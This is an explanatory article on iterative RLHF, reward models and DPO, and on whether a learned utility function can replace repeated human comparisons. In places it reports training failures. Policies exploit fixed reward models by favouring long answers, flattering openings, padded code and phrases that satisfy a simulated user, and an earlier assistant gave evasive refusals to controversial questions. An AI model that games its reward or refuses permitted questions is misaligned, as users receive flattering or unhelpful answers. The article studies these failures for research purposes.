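# Replacing repeated human comparisons with a learned utility function in iterative RLHF

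## The iterative RLHF loop and what people do in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. It suits goals that readers can recognise but not state as a rule, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and applied it to text around 2019. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one component of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on web text.

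Iterative RLHF is a cycle in which a model writes candidate texts, people say which they prefer, and developers train the model on those answers. The changed model then writes new candidates for people to compare. A cheaper version collects the preferences once, fits a scoring function to them, and uses that function for all later ranking. People contribute more than one thing to the cycle, and whether the cheaper version is good enough depends on what those contributions are.

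### Prompt, continuation, policy

A prompt is the text a model starts from, such as a question, an instruction, or a Reddit post to summarize. A continuation is a candidate text that the model writes in answer; many papers call it a response or completion. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses "continuation" literally in one of its tasks, where the model got 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and wrote the next 24.

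A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a continuation y of a prompt x gives the probability of the whole continuation, π(y|x). This makes the model a policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps situations to actions. An agent in a video game takes thousands of actions, each of which changes what happens next. In RLHF, as Lambert explains, the whole continuation normally counts as a single action, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. The training algorithm therefore needs only one number per continuation, and it shifts probability towards the continuations with high numbers.

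Developers usually make the starting model for RLHF by taking a model trained on web text and training it further on example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

### Comparing two texts instead of grading one

Training needs one number per continuation, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had reported much the same about video clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The usual explanation is that a score depends on the rater's private scale. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, and the same rater may be harsher at some times than at others. Raters don't need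 such a scale to compare two texts side by side.

The measured advantage is smaller than that explanation suggests. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators judge the same translations in several formats, and measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, alpha was 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.235 for English to German. When they picked the better of two, it was 0.238 and 0.240. Alpha rose substantially, to 0.359 for English to German, only when they compared two translations and marked the errors in each, which RLHF labellers do not normally do.

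*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), an older study, is even less favourable to comparisons. It measured agreement between raters and found an alpha of 0.231 for five-point ratings and 0.239 for pairwise choices. Correcting for each rater's tendency to score high or low raised the alpha for ratings to 0.282, above that for comparisons. Raters agreed with their own earlier answers more on pairs than on ratings (0.51 against 0.40), but with groups of 14 and 16 people, the difference was not statistically significant. People probably do compare more reliably than they grade, but by a modest margin, and mostly because with comparisons developers don't have to align raters' scales.

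Human comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who chose between two assistant answers and later saw the same pair again took the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". Training and close supervision help. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept in constant touch with their labellers, who then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Any learned substitute for people has to be judged against that level of agreement rather than against 100%.

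### One round

Each round begins by sampling two or more continuations from the current policy for each prompt in a batch. Ziegler and colleagues used four, because a labeller who has already read the prompt can compare more candidates with little extra effort. Labellers then pick the continuation they prefer, and each choice goes into a dataset with its prompt.

Next, the developers fit a utility function to the choices. This learned function r(x, y), usually called a reward model in the literature, gives each pair of prompt and continuation a number that is higher for more preferred continuations. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the starting model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Fitting means adjusting the function until preferred continuations tend to score above rejected ones. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference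 between two scores into the probability that one continuation is preferred to the other.

The last step trains the policy. It writes fresh continuations, the utility function scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a cost, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the gap between two probability distributions it uses). What the algorithm maximises is

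R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π₀ is a reference model, typically the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has come to give some continuation ten times the probability that the starting model gave it. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 that continuation loses 0.23 from its score. A continuation whose probability has not changed loses nothing.

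According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text used to fit the utility function. The second purpose suggests why fitting the function only once can be a problem, since the policy's output may move away from that text during training.

People are no longer involved at this point. In the book-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trained for two million episodes, each producing one continuation for scoring, while good results needed only 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 machine-scored continuations. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives avoiding the need to ask people about every text the policy generates as the reason for having a reward model. Replacing people with a learned function within a round is therefore ordinary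 RLHF, and the open question is what happens between rounds.

In the full loop, the trained policy writes the next batch of candidates, and people compare them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents this loop as an algorithm and identifies choices developers face when repeating it. They can refit the utility function on the newest comparisons alone or pool them with the old ones, and they can continue training the latest policy or go back to the starting model each time.

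Data that the current policy produced is called on-policy. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the very latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use it more loosely, for text from the current family of models. This looser use reflects practice. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the comparison and training steps "can be iterated continuously", but also that most of their comparisons came from models trained only on example answers. By contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the preference model and the policy roughly every week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

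### Three jobs for people

People's first job in the loop is to supply the initial preferences. A model's probabilities don't determine whether a short summary is better than a thorough one, so a person has to decide, and it matters who that person is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves.

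In later rounds, people also judge kinds of text that did not exist when the first comparisons were collected, because training changes what the policy writes. Wolf and colleagues explain that a utility function fitted to the starting model's continuations then has to score continuations unlike any in its data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, adds that the resulting error is systematic. The starting model's output is mostly mediocre, so the early comparisons contain little information about the high end of the scale, which is where training moves the policy.

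Suppose that none of the first 20,000 pairs included an answer that opens by praising the question, and that the fitted utility function happens to score warm openings slightly higher. Training then reinforces those openings, and by the second round half the answers begin with a compliment. A labeller who sees these answers will mark them down, and the refitted function will score them lower. Without new labels, the original function would keep rewarding the compliments, because the data it was fitted to included no such answers.

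People also evaluate the final model, which is a separate task. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's text to a fixed baseline, so 50% is a draw. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as the baseline. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model won 61% of comparisons after training on human feedback, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples won 43%.

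Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model on the same pool of labellers who trained it, because training may have fitted the model to their quirks. Their summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people, possibly because copied sentences are quick to verify. Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred the trained models to plain GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group did.

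A utility function cannot evaluate the policy trained on it. Training has pushed up the policy's score, so a high score shows little more than that the optimisation ran. Fortunately, this evaluation needs few human comparisons. A thousand independent ones estimate a win rate to within about three percentage points.

Research on the loop has a harder version of the same problem, since researchers need to know what people would think at many points in training and across dozens of runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) dealt with the expense by treating the scores of one large reward model as the truth. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs. They fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels and trained policies on the smaller models, and they could check the "true" score at any point. Wolf and colleagues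 did the same with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Much of the evidence about repeated and single collection comes from experiments of this type. The gold model used by Gao and colleagues always prefers the text it scores higher, so it never contradicts itself as people do. It also outputs only one number, so such experiments take for granted that a single score can express what people want.

### What a single collection would save

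For example, a project that collects 20,000 human comparisons in each of five rounds uses 100,000 in total. Collecting them only in the first round uses 20,000, a saving of 80%. Adding a final check of 1,000 comparisons to both brings the totals to 101,000 and 21,000. The 80,000 comparisons saved all come from the later rounds, where people judge what the updated policy writes.

These quantities are plausible, since Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 summary comparisons from one project. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. At one dollar the saving is $80,000, and at ten it is $800,000. The time saved may matter as much as the money. Lambert also says that a typical contract with a labelling firm delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and that work in fields like mathematics or coding must be booked weeks ahead.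 Training that depends on fresh judgements has to pause in the meantime.

Collecting comparisons over five rounds adds on-policy data, but it also yields five times as many comparisons as a single round, and more data helps by itself. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to more data led to better gold scores, with almost no learning below about 2,000 comparisons. If the full loop wins, part of its lead may therefore come from volume. A cleaner test would give both methods 100,000 comparisons, one gathering them all at the start and the other spreading them over five rounds, although this gives up the saving that made a single collection attractive.

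Suppose a human oracle, an idealised source, returns people's true judgement of any continuations. In the full loop, developers consult it every round about what the current policy writes. In the shorter version, they consult it once, or use another preference source instead, and a fixed utility function ranks everything the policy writes from then on. Under which conditions does the shorter version produce a final policy that people like as much as the one from the full loop, so that developers can drop the later human rounds?

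## Fitting a utility function once and letting it rank continuations

To drop the later rounds of human comparison, developers need a function that can rank continuations nobody has compared. They usually base it on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### From choices to scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a choice depends only on the difference between two utilities:

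P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the first utility rises further above the second.

Suppose three summaries of one Reddit post have utilities of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The first scores 0.8 higher than the second, so the model predicts that people will prefer it 69% of the time. It scores 1.5 higher than the third, which gives 82%, and the second scores 0.7 higher than the third, which gives 67%. Any two of these rates determine the other, because 0.8 and 0.7 must add up to 1.5. If people chose the first over the third only 60% of the time and the other two rates stayed the same, no three utilities could reproduce all three. The formula therefore assumes a consistency that human judgement may not have.

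Adding 100 to all three utilities doesn't change any prediction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two continuations of the same prompt. So the data can't determine whether a good limerick deserves a higher score than a good summary of a tax form, and a raw score of 2 means little without the scores of other continuations of the same prompt.

The size of the differences matters because doubling the three utilities would raise the first prediction from 69% to 83%. How often labellers disagree therefore determines the scale of the utilities. Careless labellers push that rate towards 50%, which shrinks the fitted differences and gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the score during training.

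For a comparison in which a labeller chose y_c and rejected y_r, the fitting loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Fitting minimises the average loss over all comparisons. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller picked the first summary and 1.17 if they picked the second, in which case the gradient on the difference in utility is also more than twice as large. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF book, Lambert derives this loss from maximum likelihood, so it favours the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable.

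Most developers fit the utility function in a single pass over the comparisons, since further passes overfit. Pairs that share a prompt make overfitting worse. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine continuations at a time, and nine continuations yield 36 closely related pairs, so the developers averaged all the pairs from one prompt into a single update. The standard loss doesn't account for how strongly a labeller preferred one continuation, although people repeat strong preferences more reliably than weak ones. According to Lambert, Meta added a margin for strength of preference when fitting the reward model for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

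### The loop without people

With a fitted function in hand, the rest of the cycle runs by machine:

1. Gather comparisons once, fit r to them, and freeze it.
2. Sample n continuations from the current policy for each prompt in a batch.
3. Score every continuation with r.
4. Pair the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest-scoring one, as preferred and rejected.
5. Train the policy on these pairs.
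6. Go back to step 2 with the updated policy.

Developers can also skip the pairing and pass the penalised score from the previous section directly to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Pairing became popular because it suits direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler training method from 2023.

DPO exploits the missing constant. The policy that maximises the penalised score has a known form:

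π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the utility gives r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x). The last term is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so it cancels when one utility is subtracted from another. Developers can therefore put β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of r and train the policy directly on pairs. Applied to human comparisons, DPO needs no separate utility function. In the loop above, the utility function decides which continuation in each new pair counts as preferred.

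Repeating the cycle helps even though r never changes, because the updated policy writes good continuations more often, which gives r better candidates to rank. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains the benefit using rejection sampling, which draws continuations from the starting model and keeps each with a probability that falls as its score drops below the best possible. If a typical continuation scores 1 point below the best and β is 0.1, the sampler keeps about one in 22,000. Splitting the process into 11 smaller steps, each starting from the policy that the last one produced, raises the acceptance rate at every step above 36%.

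Ranking 8 continuations with the utility function takes 8 scorings, while judging every pair would take 28 comparisons. For 16 continuations, the numbers are 16 and 120. A perfectly consistent judge could find the best and worst of 8 in 10 comparisons by knockout, but a noisy judge may need many more.

### Other automatic judges

A utility function takes one continuation and returns a number. A pairwise preference model takes two continuations and returns the probability that the first is better. It need not give each continuation a fixed score, so it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A prompted judge is a general language model that is given written instructions to pick the better continuation, without being fitted to preference data.

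Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, built all three judges from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the pairwise version, they labelled the two continuations A and B, trained the model to output the winning letter, and shuffled the order so that it wouldn't learn to favour a position. They then measured the percentage of cases in which each judge picked the better answer on the benchmark RewardBench.

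| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Utility function | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Fitting clearly helped, though an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a weak example of a prompted judge. But Lambert also says that prompted judges tend to score below fitted reward models on such benchmarks. The pairwise model did better than the utility function on mathematics and code, and about the same on everything else.

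Dong and colleagues chose the utility function for their loop because the compute needed to rank n continuations grows only in proportion to n, and because a single score is easy to adjust. Their early runs had drifted towards long answers, and they could counter this by subtracting a small amount from the score for every character.

### A learned environment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an environment determines what situation follows each action and returns a reward. Both parts are hard to learn for a robot, since a simulator has to predict how a cup slides as well as whether the task succeeded. Lambert describes the reward model as filling the environment's role of returning rewards, except that developers train it on preferences.

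For text, the rule that determines the next state is already known, so developers don't have to learn it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, with probability 1. Once developers have a utility function and a stock of prompts, they have a complete environment to train the policy in.

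This arrangement no longer holds in a long conversation, because the next state depends on what the user types after the assistant replies, which can't be obtained by appending the assistant's own tokens. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and the policy can either give one or first ask about allergies. Asking may prevent a serious mistake if the user replies "nuts", but only delays the recipe a little if the user has no allergies. A utility function fitted to single replies can at best learn how people rate such questions on average, before anyone has answered them.

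One workaround is to fix the earlier turns of the conversation. The Anthropic dialogues that Xiong and colleagues trained on contain an existing exchange and two candidates for the assistant's final reply. This restores the simple case, but another model wrote the earlier turns, so training never covers how the policy's own replies affect the rest of the conversation. MT-Bench, a chat benchmark on which Dong and colleagues report results, has a related limitation because its second question is the same regardless of how the model answered the first.

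Developers could instead have a second language model play the user. The environment would then contain two learned parts, and the policy could exploit mistakes in either, for example by learning phrases that satisfy the simulated user too easily. The utility function would also have to score whole conversations, so people would first have to compare whole conversations. Learning the reward is enough for single replies, but dialogue also requires a model of how people behave.

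### Early implementations

Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues, two overlapping teams, published early, detailed versions of the loop in which a learned utility function replaces repeated human comparisons. Xiong and colleagues call a method offline if it collects no new human feedback during training, even if the policy keeps generating new text for a fixed function to score. Many other papers, including those by Dong and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues, call this online because the text is new. "On-policy" describes only where the text came from, regardless of who or what judged it.

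The 2023 experiment comes close to the equal-budget test that the previous section asked for. Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the helpfulness dialogues and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the gold model. Three of their methods received about 77,000 gold-labelled pairs at the start and nothing afterwards:

- Plain DPO trained on those pairs directly.
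- Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) fitted a utility function, used it to filter and label samples from the starting model, and ran DPO on the result.
- Multi-step RSO repeated that process from each updated policy, which makes it a version of the substituted loop.

The fourth method, a hybrid, started with 25,000 labeled pairs and used the remaining 52,000 labels over three rounds to compare the current policy's text with the starting model's.

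| Method | Gold score, familiar prompts | Gold score, unfamiliar prompts | Wins against plain DPO, familiar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | – |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 63% |
| Hybrid with fresh labels | 2.67 | 2.46 | 67% |

A model that only imitated the preferred answers scored 0.27 on the familiar prompts. Multi-step RSO, which used the fixed function, achieved 97% of the hybrid's gain over that baseline, and plain DPO achieved 78%. The hybrid used fresh labels. Length doesn't explain multi-step RSO's improvement over DPO, since the two methods' answers had almost the same average length (240 and 241), while the hybrid's averaged 263. The gap between the hybrid and multi-step RSO was wider when GPT-4 judged 100 prompts. Counting ties as half, the hybrid scored 65% against plain DPO, and multi-step RSO scored 57%.

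This is encouraging for collecting comparisons only once, but the experiment's design favoured that approach in two ways. First, the gold model outputs a single score, which a fitted function could in principle match exactly. Second, the hybrid trained only on the pairs the gold model had labelled. It never refitted a utility function to the fresh labels to rank extra samples, as a developer with a budget for human labels could. Xiong and colleagues call the learned substitute "a second choice" after human feedback, because they expect human judgement to remain reliable when the policy has moved far from its starting point.

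In a larger run, they applied the loop to a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, using UltraRM-13B for all the ranking and setting n to 8. They evaluated the final policy on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The policy won 30.49% of comparisons, but only 24.17% after a correction for answer length, so part of the apparent progress came from longer answers.

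Dong and colleagues scaled up the recipe and released the code, data and models. They fitted the utility function to open preference datasets with about 850,000 pairs in total. People had judged only about a third of these pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had judged the rest. The team then trained a policy based on Llama-3-8B over three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round they sampled half the continuations at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a lower temperature makes sampling less random), kept the ones the function scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and ran DPO on all the pairs so far. The paper gives the number of continuations per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another, so the function scored either 480,000 or 960,000 continuations in total.

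| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Plain DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative loop with a fixed function | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding prompts from real users. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests mostly held steady or rose slightly. The plain DPO baseline trained on a different preference dataset, Nectar, so some of the nine-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 may come from the data. The study also had no arm in which people judged the later rounds, so it can't show how much better human judgments would have worked.

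Its most useful result for a developer may come from swapping utility functions. When the team replaced their own function with UltraRM-13B, the AlpacaEval 2 figure fell from 31.3% to 20.7%, below plain DPO. UltraRM-13B favored longer answers more strongly, with a correlation of 0.19 between score and answer length, against 0.06 for the team's function. It was also weak on reasoning, and the team suspected that it rewarded code padded with comments that human readers find useless. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from their own function's score raised the length-corrected figure to 38.1% and cut the average answer length by about 42%, but lowered the Arena-Hard result from 29.1 to 22.1. A fixed function passes its biases to the policy in every round, so the benefit of the loop depends heavily on which function developers freeze.

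Later work has mostly confirmed that fresh text helps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes several studies in which DPO did much better when developers collected new pairs from the updated model at each iteration. *Aletheia* (2026) compared DPO on a fixed dataset with an on-policy algorithm for training models to judge code. The on-policy algorithm led by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion.

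Many developers no longer need a fitted function for tasks with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, builds on rewards that a program computes, such as whether a code patch passes its tests, and contrasts them with neural networks "that can be fooled". No such program exists for helpfulness, tone or the quality of a summary, so the fitted function remains the usual tool for these.

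### Why old information helps twice

These gains are puzzling because a utility function contains no information about people that was not already in the comparisons. When it labels new text, it computes the labels from that same data. Under the data processing inequality from information theory, each processing step can lose information about the original source but cannot add any. Training the policy directly on the human comparisons should therefore do at least as well as training it through a fitted utility function.

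Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions the two routes end at exactly the same policy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The available utility functions match the available policies one for one, so that each utility function equals the log-probability log π(y|x) of some policy.
- Both kinds of training find the exact optimum, and the optimum is unique.
- No reference model is involved, and a bonus for randomness (entropy) with weight 1 replaces the KL penalty.

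The three summaries from earlier show why it holds. If they are the only possible continuations, with fitted utilities of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the policy that maximises expected utility plus entropy gives each one a probability proportional to e^r, which comes to 59.8%, 26.9% and 13.3%. If the logarithms of these probabilities are treated as utilities, the first two still differ by 0.8, so the policy predicts the same 69% preference. Direct training on the comparisons would have found the same policy without the utility function. A second theorem extends this to training with a reference model, where the direct method is DPO, provided the network can represent the best-fitting policies. Neither result depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible texts.

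The experiments came out differently. Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. To keep the two routes alike, they started the policy and the utility function from the same checkpoint, trained both on the same 92,900 comparisons, and used DPO with the same settings to train the policy in both cases. For the indirect route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the utility function, and trained the policy on the top and bottom ones.

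With GPT-4o as the judge, training on the utility function's rankings consistently beat training directly on the human comparisons. Its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points higher as the fraction of comparisons used got smaller. Both methods took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. The utility function could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, without new human data.

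### Explanations that fell short

At least one of the idealised assumptions must fail in practice, and Swamy and colleagues considered possible explanations. One is that a policy learns more from its own text. They find this incomplete because the labels on that text come from old data, and in principle one could compute the best policy for a given utility function without sampling anything. Another is that direct training does less to keep the policy near its reference model. This may contribute, but the gap appeared even though both methods used the same form of penalty.

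To test whether additional pairs might make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant, the team added prompts until the machine-labelled training set was nearly three times as large, but the win rate barely changed.

Utility functions might also make better use of varied data, and the Reddit comparisons come from many different models. To test whether the gains depended on this variety, the team built a narrow dataset of pairs sampled only from the starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Using the utility function to rank new samples from the DPO-trained policy still improved the policy.

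The remaining explanation, that utility functions work better on unfamiliar text, can't be the root cause of their advantage. They did work better on it in these experiments, where functions with a separate scoring layer picked the best of many samples more successfully than policies that served as their own judges. But these functions were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so something made judging easier to learn from the start.

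### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Xiong and colleagues suspected that good results are easier to recognise than to produce, noting that even small models can assess sentiment or politeness accurately. Swamy and colleagues developed this into a testable hypothesis that, on many tasks, the rule for recognising a good result is simpler than the rule for producing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from limited data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Fitting a utility function first therefore yields a fairly simple function, and later training only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple utility function, whereas direct training has to search among all policies with the same number of comparisons.

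Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. A policy that generates text faces such a choice at every token. To choose the third word of a summary, it must estimate how the summaries that begin that way will turn out, whereas a judge only has to read the finished summary. In principle, each utility function corresponds to a policy and vice versa. Computing the utility from the policy takes only a logarithm, but computing the policy from the utility requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

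Several results fit this account. A judge much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger judge did not do noticeably better, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. If the account is right, the advantage should also vanish when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, and the utility function improved on DPO by at most about one percentage point.

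A second test made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written reference. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. Again, the indirect route gave no improvement. This test is less persuasive than the first, because a function that must memorise thousands of reference summaries may rank badly, and ranking with a bad function should fail under any of the explanations.

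On the narrow dataset, ranking samples from the starting model only matched plain DPO, although the same step had clearly beaten it on the original comparisons. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the function was relabelling the same kind of text that GPT-4o had already labelled. But if judging is easier to learn than writing, the step should have helped here too, so the source of the text probably matters more than they allow.

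In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the part of the explanation that says judging suffers because the model must also learn to write. They prove that when a policy's own probabilities serve as the utility function, as in DPO, the policy can judge well even on tasks where writing a right answer is hard. It can separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin δ while its chance of writing a right answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If that chance was initially negligible, it can stay negligible.

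An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter policy learned to tell valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than a separate utility function at 98.0%, but it never wrote a valid cycle itself.

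Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of policies used as judges to their reliance on exact wording. Raising the probability of one answer may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. A separate utility function applies a scoring layer to the network's internal representation, where paraphrases tend to lie close together. In tests on six models, separate utility functions did better when the team paraphrased or translated the answers, but policies used as judges did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

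This weakens the claim that DPO-style models judge badly because writing is hard, but it weakens the case for ranking with a fitted function less. The Hamiltonian policy had learned the comparisons almost perfectly and still could not write a valid cycle, so direct training can teach a model to recognise good answers without teaching it to produce them. Where the policy already writes a good answer sometimes, as it does with summaries, sampling many and reinforcing the best is a plausible way to close that gap.

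*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that judging can need less data, at least in a constructed theoretical example where the true utility depends on only k of the text's d features. With n comparisons, the estimation error of reward fitting can shrink in proportion to k · log(d) / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, DPO would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

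In the same study, Shi and colleagues show that the advantage depends on which model is too limited. If the policy network can't represent the ideal policy but the utility function can represent the true preferences, fitting the function first is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If the utility function can't represent the true preferences but the policy network can represent the ideal policy, DPO is at least as good, because errors in the function's scores carry over into everything trained on them. They prove these results for unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove the error.

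Swamy and colleagues expect ranking to help more on tasks that need longer planning, such as conversations over many turns, but they leave testing this to future work. Their baseline was trained directly on the same comparisons, and they collected no new judgements of the updated policy's text in any run. The 10 to 12 points therefore measure how much more a fitted function can get out of existing comparisons. However well a function learns from old pairs, its scores for anything missing from them, such as the opening compliments in the earlier example, will be accidental.

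## Three sources of preferences: human comparisons, Direct Principle Feedback and Constitutional AI

What a utility function can learn before it is frozen depends on where its comparisons come from. They originally came from people. Two cheaper methods use language models that follow written principles: Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, and Direct Principle Feedback, a simplified version that a group of open-model researchers published in 2024.

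All three methods can be applied to the same request. A user asks, "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" In one draft answer, the assistant agrees and names an (invented) app that will do it. The other is a curt refusal, "I can't answer that." *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the request and the app answer as an example, and quotes the refusal as typical of Anthropic's earlier assistant.

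### Human comparisons

A labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the one they prefer. Each data point contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and developers fit the Bradley-Terry model to many of these.

Labellers should choose the app answer when asked which draft is more helpful, and the refusal when asked which is less harmful. Anthropic collected the two kinds of comparison separately, and for harmlessness it had workers try to provoke the model into bad behaviour. A function fitted to both collections can therefore often apply the right standard based on the request. A borderline request, such as how to recover a forgotten wifi password, gives less indication of which standard applies.

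The wording of the instructions matters too. For its earlier assistant, Anthropic told workers to choose the more harmless answer. Workers rewarded curt refusals because they do no harm. As a result, the assistant often refused controversial questions and could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. When Bai and colleagues tested Constitutional AI, they told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. They also switched from workers on Upwork and MTurk to workers from the firm Surge AI. But they still trained the utility function for their human-feedback runs on the old labels. Late in those runs, the new workers rated the policy as less and less harmless, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

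The old labels were correct under the instructions at the time, but the developers later changed their minds about what a good refusal looks like. A frozen utility function can't reflect such a change, so comparisons collected only once can go out of date even if the policy keeps producing the same text.

Ties are a smaller problem. The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so a labeller who finds two drafts equally good has to guess or choose by something trivial, such as length. Developers can discard ties, but then the function doesn't learn which differences don't matter. They can also count a tie as half a win for each draft. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss becomes −½ · log σ(d) − ½ · log σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0, so each tie pulls the two scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to learn from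 ties too.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but doesn't remove bias. If careful labellers prefer the refusal 90% of the time and a fifth of all labels are random, the labels still favour the refusal 82% of the time. But if a judge always favours the longer answer, more labels from it won't correct that bias.

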